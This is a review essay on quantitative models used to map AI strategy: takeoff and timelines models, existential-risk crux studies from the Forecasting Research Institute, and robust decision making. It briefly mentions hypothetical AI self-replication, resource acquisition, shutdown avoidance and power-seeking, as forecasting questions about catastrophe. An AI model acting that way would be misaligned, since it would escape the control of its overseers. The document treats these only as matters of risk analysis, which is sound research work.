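Tom Davidson's influential 2023 model of AI takeoff speed starts from effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. One input is the effective compute AI needs to automate all tasks, which mostly affects when full automation arrives. Another is the gap between that amount and the amount needed to automate 20 per cent of tasks, which mostly affects how suddenly full automation arrives.

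Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* revised the model's inputs and moved the date to about 2030. One of the two main reasons for the change was evidence that the inputs to AI, which researchers can measure, had been growing five times as fast as the model had estimated. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a report on the importance of each parameter, but describes the analysis behind it as superficial.

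*GATE* (2025), also by Epoch AI, connects a similar account of automation to a model of the world economy. Investment buys computing power, which automates work, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. The speed of automation depends mainly on the "FLOP gap", the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the first additional automation and full automation. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a gap of three would take three years to cross and a gap of eight would take eight. The FLOP gap therefore corresponds closely to takeoff speed on a strategy map.

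Some of the model's results hold when its assumptions change. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* turned on three complications that slow growth: investors' uncertainty, benefits of research that investors can't capture, and obstacles to workers changing jobs. Growth was still explosive near full automation, and it was 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks. The exact numbers are less reliable. When Epoch AI announced the model, it acknowledged that the default settings immediately put 20 per cent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, which it called unrealistic.

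Testing more settings wouldn't fix what *GATE* leaves out. In *GATE review*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that some of the model's assumptions effectively ignored superhuman performance, including the possibility that very capable AI could speed up the building of chip factories. *GATE* also has a single planner investing for everyone's benefit instead of competing companies, so the number of actors and the size of the leader's lead can't affect its results.

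*GATE* lets users test policies, such as a cap on large training runs, a tax on hardware or a subsidy for research. But it scores the results by how much people consume over time, which doesn't account for a loss of control. In the basic version, the planner already invests as well as possible, so a cap that had any effect could only lower the score. Someone who used the model to choose a policy would be ranking outcomes without giving any value to safety.

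### Doublings that get easier

The AI Futures Project's models start from measurements of what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests these systems, estimates each one's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to the level at which AI could replace a company's programmers. Time horizons might keep doubling at a steady rate, or they might double faster as each doubling gets easier than the last.

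The project's earlier timelines model accompanied *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. A critic who writes as titotal objected to the accelerating version of the trend, which made the forecast surprisingly insensitive to how capable AI already was. In an invented example, the time horizon is four hours, the next doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. AI would reach 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, in 36 months. If the time horizon started at 15 milliseconds, almost a million times shorter, this would take only 12 months longer, because even infinitely many doublings would take just 50 months in total. With a steady doubling time of five months, the lower starting point would add more than eight years.

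The modellers replied that they would have thought strong acceleration much less likely if AI had started from such a low level. They had in effect fitted the assumption to the current time horizon, and they admitted that the simulation implemented acceleration rather crudely. The reply explains why an absurd starting point produces an absurd result, but it also concedes much of titotal's point, because the forecast then depends heavily on a judgment about acceleration that the measurements don't settle.

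The replacement, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and then improves itself without human researchers. The median date for fully automated coding moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mostly because the team changed how it modelled the automation of research. The team says changes to the model altered its views more than new evidence did. This supports Froolow's worry about structure better than Froolow's own example does.

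The new model has 33 parameters, and its makers say that some matter much more than others. The main controls on the model's website adjust the five most influential ones. The assumption about whether doublings get easier stands out. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing it can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Another user, who made every doubling equally hard, got 2042. One participant in a discussion of the models thought recent evidence might already count against the latest dates, because a good model should also reproduce how much AI was speeding up research in 2025 and afterwards.

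Errors in the current time horizon matter less than this, though they aren't negligible. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered the estimates for recent AI systems by up to 20 per cent. If the time horizon doubles every five months, a 20 per cent reduction alone delays a steady trend by about 1.6 months. The correction also makes the trend less steep, because it had a smaller effect on older systems, so the total delay would be longer.

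METR built the simpler model partly because a complex one can be more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand. With eight parameters, it predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. That is close to the larger model's original date for automated coding, but the milestones differ, so the match is only weak evidence that the extra 25 parameters are unnecessary. The larger model's users have also changed their forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the median forecast of one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a new version of METR's data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

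Different inputs matter most for takeoff speed. Once AI can do all the coding, a lack of computing power for experiments limits how much further gains in coding help. The fastest takeoffs usually happen when AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With one forecaster's settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three. The forecaster then raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. On a map that divided fast takeoff from slow at three years, this adjustment for factors outside the model would make fast takeoff more likely than slow.

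### A model that produces a choice

In a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are already alive. Without much better medicine they will die anyway, so waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer but also means more deaths. For many of the parameter settings Bostrom tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

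A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows what produces a result like this. Suppose a successful superintelligence would let everyone live another 1,000 years, the risk that it kills everyone is 7 per cent, and 1 per cent of people die each year before it arrives. Each person then loses about 0.01 × 0.93 × 1,000 = 9.3 years of expected life by waiting a year. If the wait lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as in Froolow's tentative estimate, each person gains only one year. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.93 percentage points.

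The rate of progress in safety therefore matters more than the current level of risk. If the risk were 30 per cent instead of 7, the threshold would fall only to 0.7 points a year. A confident estimate of the total risk, which Carlsmith's model provides, would do little to settle the question of timing.

The calculation is also very sensitive to a value judgment about whose lives count. Extinction would prevent future generations from existing, while a year's delay would hardly affect them. If future generations have more than about eight times as much at stake as everyone alive today, waiting is better even when it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points.

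The calculation also assumes that waiting a year delays superintelligence by a full year, which might not be true if only one developer pauses. If a laboratory postponed a large training run by six weeks, its smaller experiments and its rivals' work could continue, so dangerous capabilities would probably arrive less than six weeks later.

### Where the rankings agree

The table matches the most influential inputs to the variables of a strategy map.

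| Model | Most influential inputs | Related map variable | Choices it can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carlsmith** | Whether safe AI is much harder to build; whether people can contain the damage | Alignment difficulty | None |
| **Froolow's race** | Whether alignment comes before catastrophe | Alignment difficulty, timelines | Earlier or later AI |
| **Davidson** | Compute needed for full automation; the gap before it | Timelines, takeoff speed | None directly |
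| ***GATE*** | The FLOP gap | Takeoff speed | Caps, taxes and subsidies |
| **AI Futures Project** | Whether doublings get easier; how fast research taste improves | Timelines, takeoff speed | None directly |
| **Bostrom's timing problem** | Progress in safety; whose lives count | Alignment difficulty, ranking of outcomes | Launch dates |

The models of risk broadly agree that alignment and containment are dominant inputs, and the models of progress agree that the shape of the path to full automation matters a great deal. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Froolow's models and the Analytica model all descend from Carlsmith's, and *GATE* uses much the same approach to automation as Davidson's model. The risk and progress models also measure different things, so combining their rankings can't show whether alignment difficulty matters more than takeoff speed.

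None of the six takes verification as an input or represents the size of one developer's lead over another, so their rankings aren't evidence that a map can omit those variables. Race models such as Gan's come closer to representing the choice between strategies because they can compare restraint by one laboratory with a rule that binds all laboratories. But Gan's model doesn't include a leader that uses its advantage to stop the others.

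Only Bostrom's model is designed to pick the best option, and its options are dates. None of these models compares decisive action with a cooperative process. They can still supply probabilities for some of a map's states, such as the chance of a takeoff within three years, but the map maker has to score each strategy.

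## How much a few cruxes explain

Models like these leave plenty of room for disagreement. If a few questions explained most of it, a short map could use them as its variables. The Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how to improve predictions, has looked for such questions in two studies. Both concern the worst outcome, in which AI wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it.

### Eight weeks of argument

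The institute had already tried to bring opponents together in a 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-range predictions). The other eleven were experts worried about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

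Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out.

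Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wrote about the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). Stubborn disagreement also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had collaborated with opponents. Only about 34 per cent said that beliefs had changed, while 24 per cent said they hadn't and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers.

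### How the institute scores a question

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for longer forecasts, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". From those numbers, the researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

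McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain how the institute turns such estimates into a score. If an answer moves someone's probability of catastrophe from *q* to *p*, the size of the update is

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The value of information is the average update, weighted by the chance of each answer:

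P(yes) × D(*p* if yes, *q*) + P(no) × D(*p* if no, *q*)

A question has the most value if its answer reveals whether the catastrophe will happen, and that maximum is −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). Dividing the question's value by this maximum gives the percentage of maximum value of information. This percentage measures an expected change in belief, whereas the value of information for a decision measures the gain from choosing better.

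Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent and thinks a question has a 35 per cent chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk to 28 per cent, while a "no" would lower it to about 15.7 per cent. The two updates are 0.0184 and 0.0061, and their average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.0104. The question's score is that average divided by the maximum of 0.5004, or about 2.1 per cent.

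A question can therefore score low even if its answer could change someone's mind by a fairly large amount. Someone who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 25 per cent might see a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to about 6 per cent, while the other answer would raise it to about 30 per cent. That question would score only about 5 per cent, because even the more reassuring answer would leave them unsure whether the catastrophe will happen.

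### Each group had its own cruxes

The table gives the median scores of some of the questions that ranked highest for one group or the other.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
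| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0% | 2.43% |
| Will major powers be at war for at least a year? | 0% | 2.04% |
| Will there be a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment? | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Each group's best question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The answer may predict well what participants will believe in 2030, but it is no use as a variable on a map. Those people would presumably change their minds for a reason, and the map should include that reason instead.

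Otherwise, the worried group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence that AI could kill on a huge scale or would seek power. Some popular topics scored zero with the median member of each group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year and whether the government would require testing before AI systems are deployed. The wording of the questions may explain some of the zeros, because both groups thought it important whether AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals, yet two questions on that subject scored zero.

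People on the same side also had different cruxes. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question, the median score was 5.3 per cent for the worried group and 9.5 per cent for the sceptics, far above the scores in the table. Some of that difference is probably luck, since the highest of dozens of hurried estimates tends to be too high. But a map built on one person's cruxes might still look irrelevant to someone on the same side.

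### Why one question closes so little of the gap

The question of whether METR would find the dangerous abilities did the most to narrow the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic, "Blake", who put the risk at 0.2 per cent, and a worried participant, "Yael", who put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would hardly move, so the gap would widen from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

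Yael put the chance of a "yes" at 31.5 per cent and Blake put it at 15, and the researchers used a compromise of about 22. Weighting the two gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than the original 22.7. The published figure is 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent. It differs because the researchers calculated that percentage on a logarithmic measure of disagreement and then applied it to the original gap.

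The reduction is small because Yael's estimate of 22.9 per cent is already the average of 30.5 and 19.4, weighted by the chance Yael gives each answer, so Yael has no reason to expect the answer to lower it on average. The expected gap shrinks only because the compromise probability of a "yes" is lower than Yael's. Sceptics have even less room to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it at 1 per cent.

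The Forecasting Research Institute warns that no single question is likely to reconcile people who disagree a lot, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives an invented case in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 40. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but one gives that growth a 1 per cent chance and the other 44. Learning whether the growth happened would remove about 99 per cent of their disagreement, though the real participants found no question like that.

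Some answers would probably drive people further apart. Riley, a worried participant, put the risk at 30 per cent and would lower it to 15 if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, but raise it to about 34 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and wouldn't change it either way. Riley and Claire's compromise figure for the chance that the researchers would halve their estimates is only about 5 per cent, so the expected gap between the two grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

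Much of the disagreement also concerns events long after 2030. Both groups gave AI about a 90 per cent chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40 and 30 per cent, to a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years.

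Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to four issues: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The first two are close to takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, which is some support for putting both on a map. But the four issues come from the researchers' reading of the debate, and nobody measured how much of the disagreement each explains.

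### Better questions from interviews

The institute's other study tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee built a conditional tree, a diagram that starts from the probability of extinction by 2100 and shows how events before then would change it. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about twenty minutes on each question that passed this first screening.

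The best question was, roughly, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and society would fail to respond effectively. It scored 6.34 per cent on average, and a "yes" would have raised the forecasters' mean estimate of the risk about 23-fold. The best question from existing forecasting platforms, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

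So looking for cruxes systematically seems to produce better questions than picking popular ones, but even the best question would leave most of the forecasters' uncertainty in place. The one-minute screening had eliminated that question, and the researchers added it back later. As a check on the screening, they had also kept a low-ranked question about AI making purchases by itself, and experts gave it the second-highest score among the 2030 questions. A map maker who drops variables on first impressions could also lose important ones.

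The two sides may share more than the first study found, judging by one question. Of the 2030 questions, both the superforecasters and a separate group of experts gave their highest score to whether AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from things like their money, the vote or the internet. A "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimate by about 13 and nearly double the experts'.

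These rankings are fragile, though, because only four to six experts answered each question, so one strong opinion could raise a question's average. Every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. All eight superforecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the second study isn't an independent check on the first.

### What several cruxes might explain together

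Scores for single questions can't be added up, because cruxes, like the variables of a map, can overlap or be informative only together. The adversarial collaboration didn't ask participants how they would respond to several answers at once, so we can't infer from its 5 per cent figure how much a set of cruxes could explain.

McCaslin and colleagues did ask about combinations of four high-scoring yes-or-no questions. Two were the ones about mass deaths and about people losing access to money or the vote. The other two were whether pathogens able to cause extinction would become feasible and whether developers would have to disable an AI system that was seeking power. The superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of answers and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred.

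Estimates like these can show whether two answers tend to go together and how much one adds once the other is known. But they take a lot of work. Covering all 33 quick questions from the first study this way would mean judging about 8.6 billion combinations. Only the sceptical superforecasters did the exercise, so how the worried group's cruxes overlap is largely unknown.

A developer of forecasting software criticized the adversarial collaboration on different grounds, arguing that a list of cruxes, even with scores, doesn't give readers a model of the world that they can use to update their own. The developer also bet that participants would have converged more if they had worked from explicit models such as Carlsmith's or Davidson's. The criticism seems right, because readers can know that a finding by METR would raise Yael's estimate without knowing what Yael thinks would happen next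 or what could prevent it. The bet is more doubtful, since Carlsmith's reviewers all had the same six premises and still gave very different probabilities.

The same critic doubted that a good forecasting record can show whose numbers to trust. Even after years of tournaments, few forecasters have answered enough difficult questions to learn to tell a 0.1 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk.

### Cruxes of belief and cruxes of strategy

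Both studies looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. A strategy map instead needs questions whose answers would change what someone thinks a government or developer should do.

A large disagreement about risk may not affect a choice. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of catastrophe, which means removing 10 percentage points by the worried group's final median estimate and 0.06 by the sceptics'. If the policy's downsides were as bad as 0.05 points of extra risk, both groups should support it. If they were as bad as 15 points, both should oppose it. The disagreement matters only if the downsides are equivalent to between 0.06 and 10 points. One participant thought a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most people and a 25 per cent chance called for the same response, because both were "too damn high".

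People can also agree about the risk and disagree about strategy. Two advisers who both put the risk at 20 per cent might recommend opposite policies because only one believes inspectors could catch a country breaking a treaty. Verification would be their crux, but a study that collected only their risk estimates would show no disagreement to explain.

Even the answers to the policy questions don't measure what a policy would achieve. The median worried participant put the risk at 9 per cent if governments enforced a pause of at least six months on AI development by 2030, and at about 22 per cent if they didn't. That 13-point difference can't be read as the effect of a pause, because a world in which governments agree on one is probably also a world in which they can cooperate on other things, or in which AI has already frightened them. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took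 such clues into account, so the answers mix the effect of an event with what it indicates about the world, and a map maker has to separate the two.

Some disagreements about strategy aren't about predictions. The working paper *Why They Disagree*, which analyses debates on a popular podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A forecasting question can settle a factual premise, but not a moral one, such as a ranking of the outcomes.

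### RAND's three cruxes

A much shorter list comes from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. It asks why experts disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues name three cruxes:

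- **Capability:** whether today's methods will get there with more computing power and data, or whether AI needs fundamentally new approaches. They would look at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar problems.
- **Diffusion:** how quickly such AI would transform the economy and society. This is about adoption, not about how soon rivals obtain the technology. Sarma and colleagues think it may be hard to settle before such AI exists.
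- **Takeoff:** how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. The most useful evidence is how much AI research AI systems are doing, but the best data on that belong to the laboratories.

Sarma and colleagues describe two main positions on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff, which could combine in twelve ways, but their summary table has four rows. The row with the earliest arrival dates also assumes that AI speeds up its own development and compresses takeoff. No row combines an early arrival with a gradual takeoff, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the two can go together. This omission is important for someone choosing a strategy, because a gradual takeoff could leave years to negotiate even if human-level AI came soon.

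The three cruxes also leave out alignment difficulty, the offence–defence balance, lead size, actor count and verification. An account of timelines can reasonably omit these, since it doesn't need them to explain why one expert expects general AI in 2030 and another in 2050. But two countries could agree on all three cruxes and still not know whether to sign a treaty. Sarma and colleagues, who sort policies by how much they depend on timelines, note that people who accept the same forecast may act differently because their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

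The review also does not measure how much of the disagreement each crux explains. It synthesises existing work. Language models drafted it, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Definitions alone can shift forecasts by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

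The institute's results suggest that the capability crux matters less for risk than for timelines. The sceptics and the worried group gave almost the same probability to very capable AI by 2100, but their risk estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Their dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart, which looks more like a disagreement about takeoff, or about how much power capable machines would acquire, than about capability.

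### Whether progress has narrowed the disagreement

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved earlier. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, and Sarma and colleagues find a similar shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. But forecasts can all move earlier without getting closer together. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

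Some short-range predictions from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so both groups predicted too late a date, but the experts were closer. This is a reason to give the experts' forecasts of capabilities somewhat more weight. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the two groups often agreed about near-term progress and still disagreed about extinction.

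The adversarial collaboration helps explain why impressive progress might not bring people together. One question concerned advances in AI coding, which both groups thought more likely than not by 2030. The median worried participant would put the risk at 25 per cent if the advances happened and 16 per cent if they didn't. The median sceptic would stay at 0.12 per cent either way, so the groups could end up further apart with the advances than without them.

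Repeated surveys of the same people would be a better test of whether views are converging. The institute has set up a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published a working paper in November 2025 on experts' views of AI capabilities, adoption and impact. Agreement on capabilities and adoption would help a map maker estimate takeoff speed and timelines. To find out whether experts agree on what to do, the institute would have to ask them which strategy they would choose under different conditions, and which answers would change that choice.

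## Searching many scenarios for the few conditions that defeat a policy

A map maker can run a policy through thousands of simulated futures and look for what the failures have in common, instead of asking experts which answers would change their choice. The simulation can then include every variable that might matter, while the advice mentions only the few that make the policy fail.

### Robust decision making

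Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a method of this kind that they developed at RAND, called robust decision making. It is for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its states are or which outcomes are better. AI strategy arguably has all three problems. The method goes roughly as follows:

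1. Analysts list the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the policy options, and the measures by which different people would judge the results.
2. They build a simulation that connects these, and run it for hundreds to millions of combinations of policy and future.
3. In each future, they compare every policy with the best one available there. A policy's shortfall is its regret.
4. They take a policy with low regret in most futures, look for the futures where its regret is high, and revise the policy to cope with them.
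5. When they can't improve it further, they describe the futures that still defeat it, so that decision-makers know what they are betting on.

The analysis can start without agreement on how probable each future is. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that the computing is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried the method on the conflict between economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. Their simulation had 43 uncertain inputs, such as how fast economies would grow and how fast innovation would reduce the pollution from each unit of output. A map of 43 variables with only two states each would have 8.8 trillion cells. They used four measures of success because people disagree about whether to focus mainly on rich countries or on the whole world, and about whether to count environmental damage as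 well as income and length of life.

No fixed policy was robust, from staying the course to a crash effort against pollution. The chosen policy sets a target for ten years ahead and adjusts the effort each year to reach it, with a "safety valve" that eases the effort if the cost gets too high. Policymakers who follow it have to watch progress towards the target and the cost of getting there. They don't need to know the 43 inputs, because the policy responds to the effects of those inputs as they appear.

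That is a large reduction, although the demonstration was simpler than a real decision. It began with a single policy instrument, a pollution tax, and Lempert and colleagues don't offer the result as advice.

### What the failures have in common

Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to make sense of failures scattered across many variables, which are hard to interpret by eye. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes the aim as finding sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

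The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Each run of the simulation is a point in a space with one dimension for each variable, and the algorithm starts with a box that contains all the points. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a tool for exploring transport models, the algorithm then takes each variable and tries cutting off either the runs with the lowest values or those with the highest. Each cut is small, which is why the method is called "patient". The algorithm makes whichever cut leaves the highest concentration of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the smaller box.

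Suppose a map maker runs a cooperative process through 1,000 futures that differ in seven variables, and it fails in 200 of them, so 20 per cent of the runs in the box are failures at first. The algorithm has 14 possible cuts, each of which would remove a tenth of the runs. The 100 runs with the best inspections contain only two failures, so removing them leaves 198 failures among 900 runs, or 22 per cent. If no other cut leaves a higher share of failures, the algorithm makes that one and continues.

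In these futures, inspectors have anything from a zero to a 100 per cent chance of catching a violation, and rivals take up to 20 months to copy a new system. The algorithm might end with a box that contains only the futures where the chance of detection is below 40 per cent and copying takes less than nine months. It holds 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Analysts judge such a box in three ways:

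- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent.
- **Density** is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Here it is 150 out of 180, or 83 per cent.
- **Interpretability** is how easily people can understand the box. The fewer variables a box restricts, the easier it is to understand, and this one restricts two of the seven.

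The map maker could now advise a government to choose the cooperative process unless inspections are weak and copying is fast. Without that combination, the process still fails in 50 of 820 runs, or about 6 per cent.

Further cuts tend to raise density but lower coverage. If the box also required alignment to be hard, it might hold 105 runs with 100 failures. Density would be 95 per cent but coverage only 50 per cent, and the reader would have a third variable to check. The analyst has to decide where to stop, and can then search the remaining runs for a second box.

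The density of 83 per cent is a share of simulated runs and depends on which futures the map maker chose to simulate, so it isn't the probability that the process will fail if both conditions hold.

The box also doesn't show that another policy would do better. If decisive action failed in 140 of the same 150 runs, weak inspections and fast copying would mostly be signs of a bad future, whatever the government chose. For a strategy map, it makes sense to count a run as a failure only if the policy has high regret, so that the search looks for conditions that change which policy is best.

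### Boxes in practice

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software package, repeats a search that Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published in 2010. Of the 882 runs, 89 had the kind of result the analysts wanted to explain. The algorithm restricted six variables to find a box of 45 runs, all of which had that result. The box's density was therefore 100 per cent, but its coverage was only 51 per cent because it left out the other 44 runs with that result.

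*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns that the algorithm used to search for the conditions that defeat a policy tends to overfit, picking up chance patterns in the runs. It reports a check in which analysts repeated a search on resampled data with nine uncertain inputs, including biomass supply and the yield of plant-based fuel. Every input appeared in the results of at least half of the repeats, so the check did little to separate the important inputs from the rest.

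One remedy is to reject any box with a restriction that could easily be due to chance. Another is to run the search on different subsets of variables, which would show a map maker how good a box can get with one variable, two, and so on. With only seven variables, this is practical.

The algorithm can also miss the best box because it makes one cut at a time. In the earlier example of two governments' inspection systems, a treaty failed only if the systems didn't match. No first cut would change the share of failures, so the algorithm would have no basis for choosing one.

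Some searches reduce many scenarios to a few conditions. RAND studied the Colorado River, on which seven American states rely. According to Water Politics' *U.S. Southwest*, which reprints a RAND article, water deliveries are in danger if the river's flow drops further below average and a severe dry period lasts eight years or more. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that conserving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater were consistently effective. Other options, such as desalinating seawater, could help in futures that call for more investment.

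What counts as a failure depends on who is using the river. Water News Network's *Complex Dynamics of Water Shortages Highlighted in Study* describes how Cornell engineers simulated more than a million futures for the basin to see how changes in climate and demand might affect different users. An AI strategy that works well for the leading country might likewise look like a failure to its allies.

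### Simulating AI governance

An online proposal from 2026 suggests applying these methods to AI governance. Its author had seen many forecasts and illustrative scenarios, but knew of nobody who was simulating large numbers of futures to test AI policies. The proposal was to build an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, or to set up a consultancy to do the work for them. In one example, China blockades or invades Taiwan, and what follows depends on whether the island's chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government will help control exports of chipmaking machines.

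As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts, but proposes a registry of emergency plans rather than a simulation. Researchers at RAND, where the method originated, have proposed several AI strategies meant to hold up in many futures, but seem to have found them by judgment.

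The main difficulty is that a search can find only what the model contains. If rivals in the model can't sabotage the leader's data centres, the search will never show sabotage defeating decisive action, no matter how many futures the computer runs. The search can also return the modeller's assumptions as if they were discoveries. A modeller who assumes that governments cheat whenever inspections are weak will find that weak inspections defeat agreements.

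Lempert and colleagues partly checked their simulation against history by requiring it to reproduce past trends. Modellers of AI strategy could check only some of their inputs this way, because the main choice has no precedent.

The environmental simulation also leaves out how one region's policy might affect another's, which was reasonable for a demonstration. A simulation of decisive action would have to include such effects, because the result depends heavily on how rivals react.

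A model for this purpose needs breadth more than detail. Lempert and colleagues decided against several more detailed models because none could produce a wide enough range of futures. They also asked a group of RAND experts to imagine surprises that would break with current trends, added these to the simulation and tested the policy again. This method can't cover surprises that nobody thinks of. A related problem, described in the 2026 proposal, is that if several think tanks adapt the same model, their plans may all fail for the same reason.

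### Robust policies for AI

Sullivan and Feldman look for policies that work in several of their eight worlds. Sarma and colleagues consider some policies worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. These include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on a particular forecast. Aggressive near-term safety requirements are based on short timelines, while waiting to see what happens to jobs is based on longer ones.

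Sarma and colleagues also consider the argument that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. Premature regulation also does harm, but the harm is harder to see because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued.

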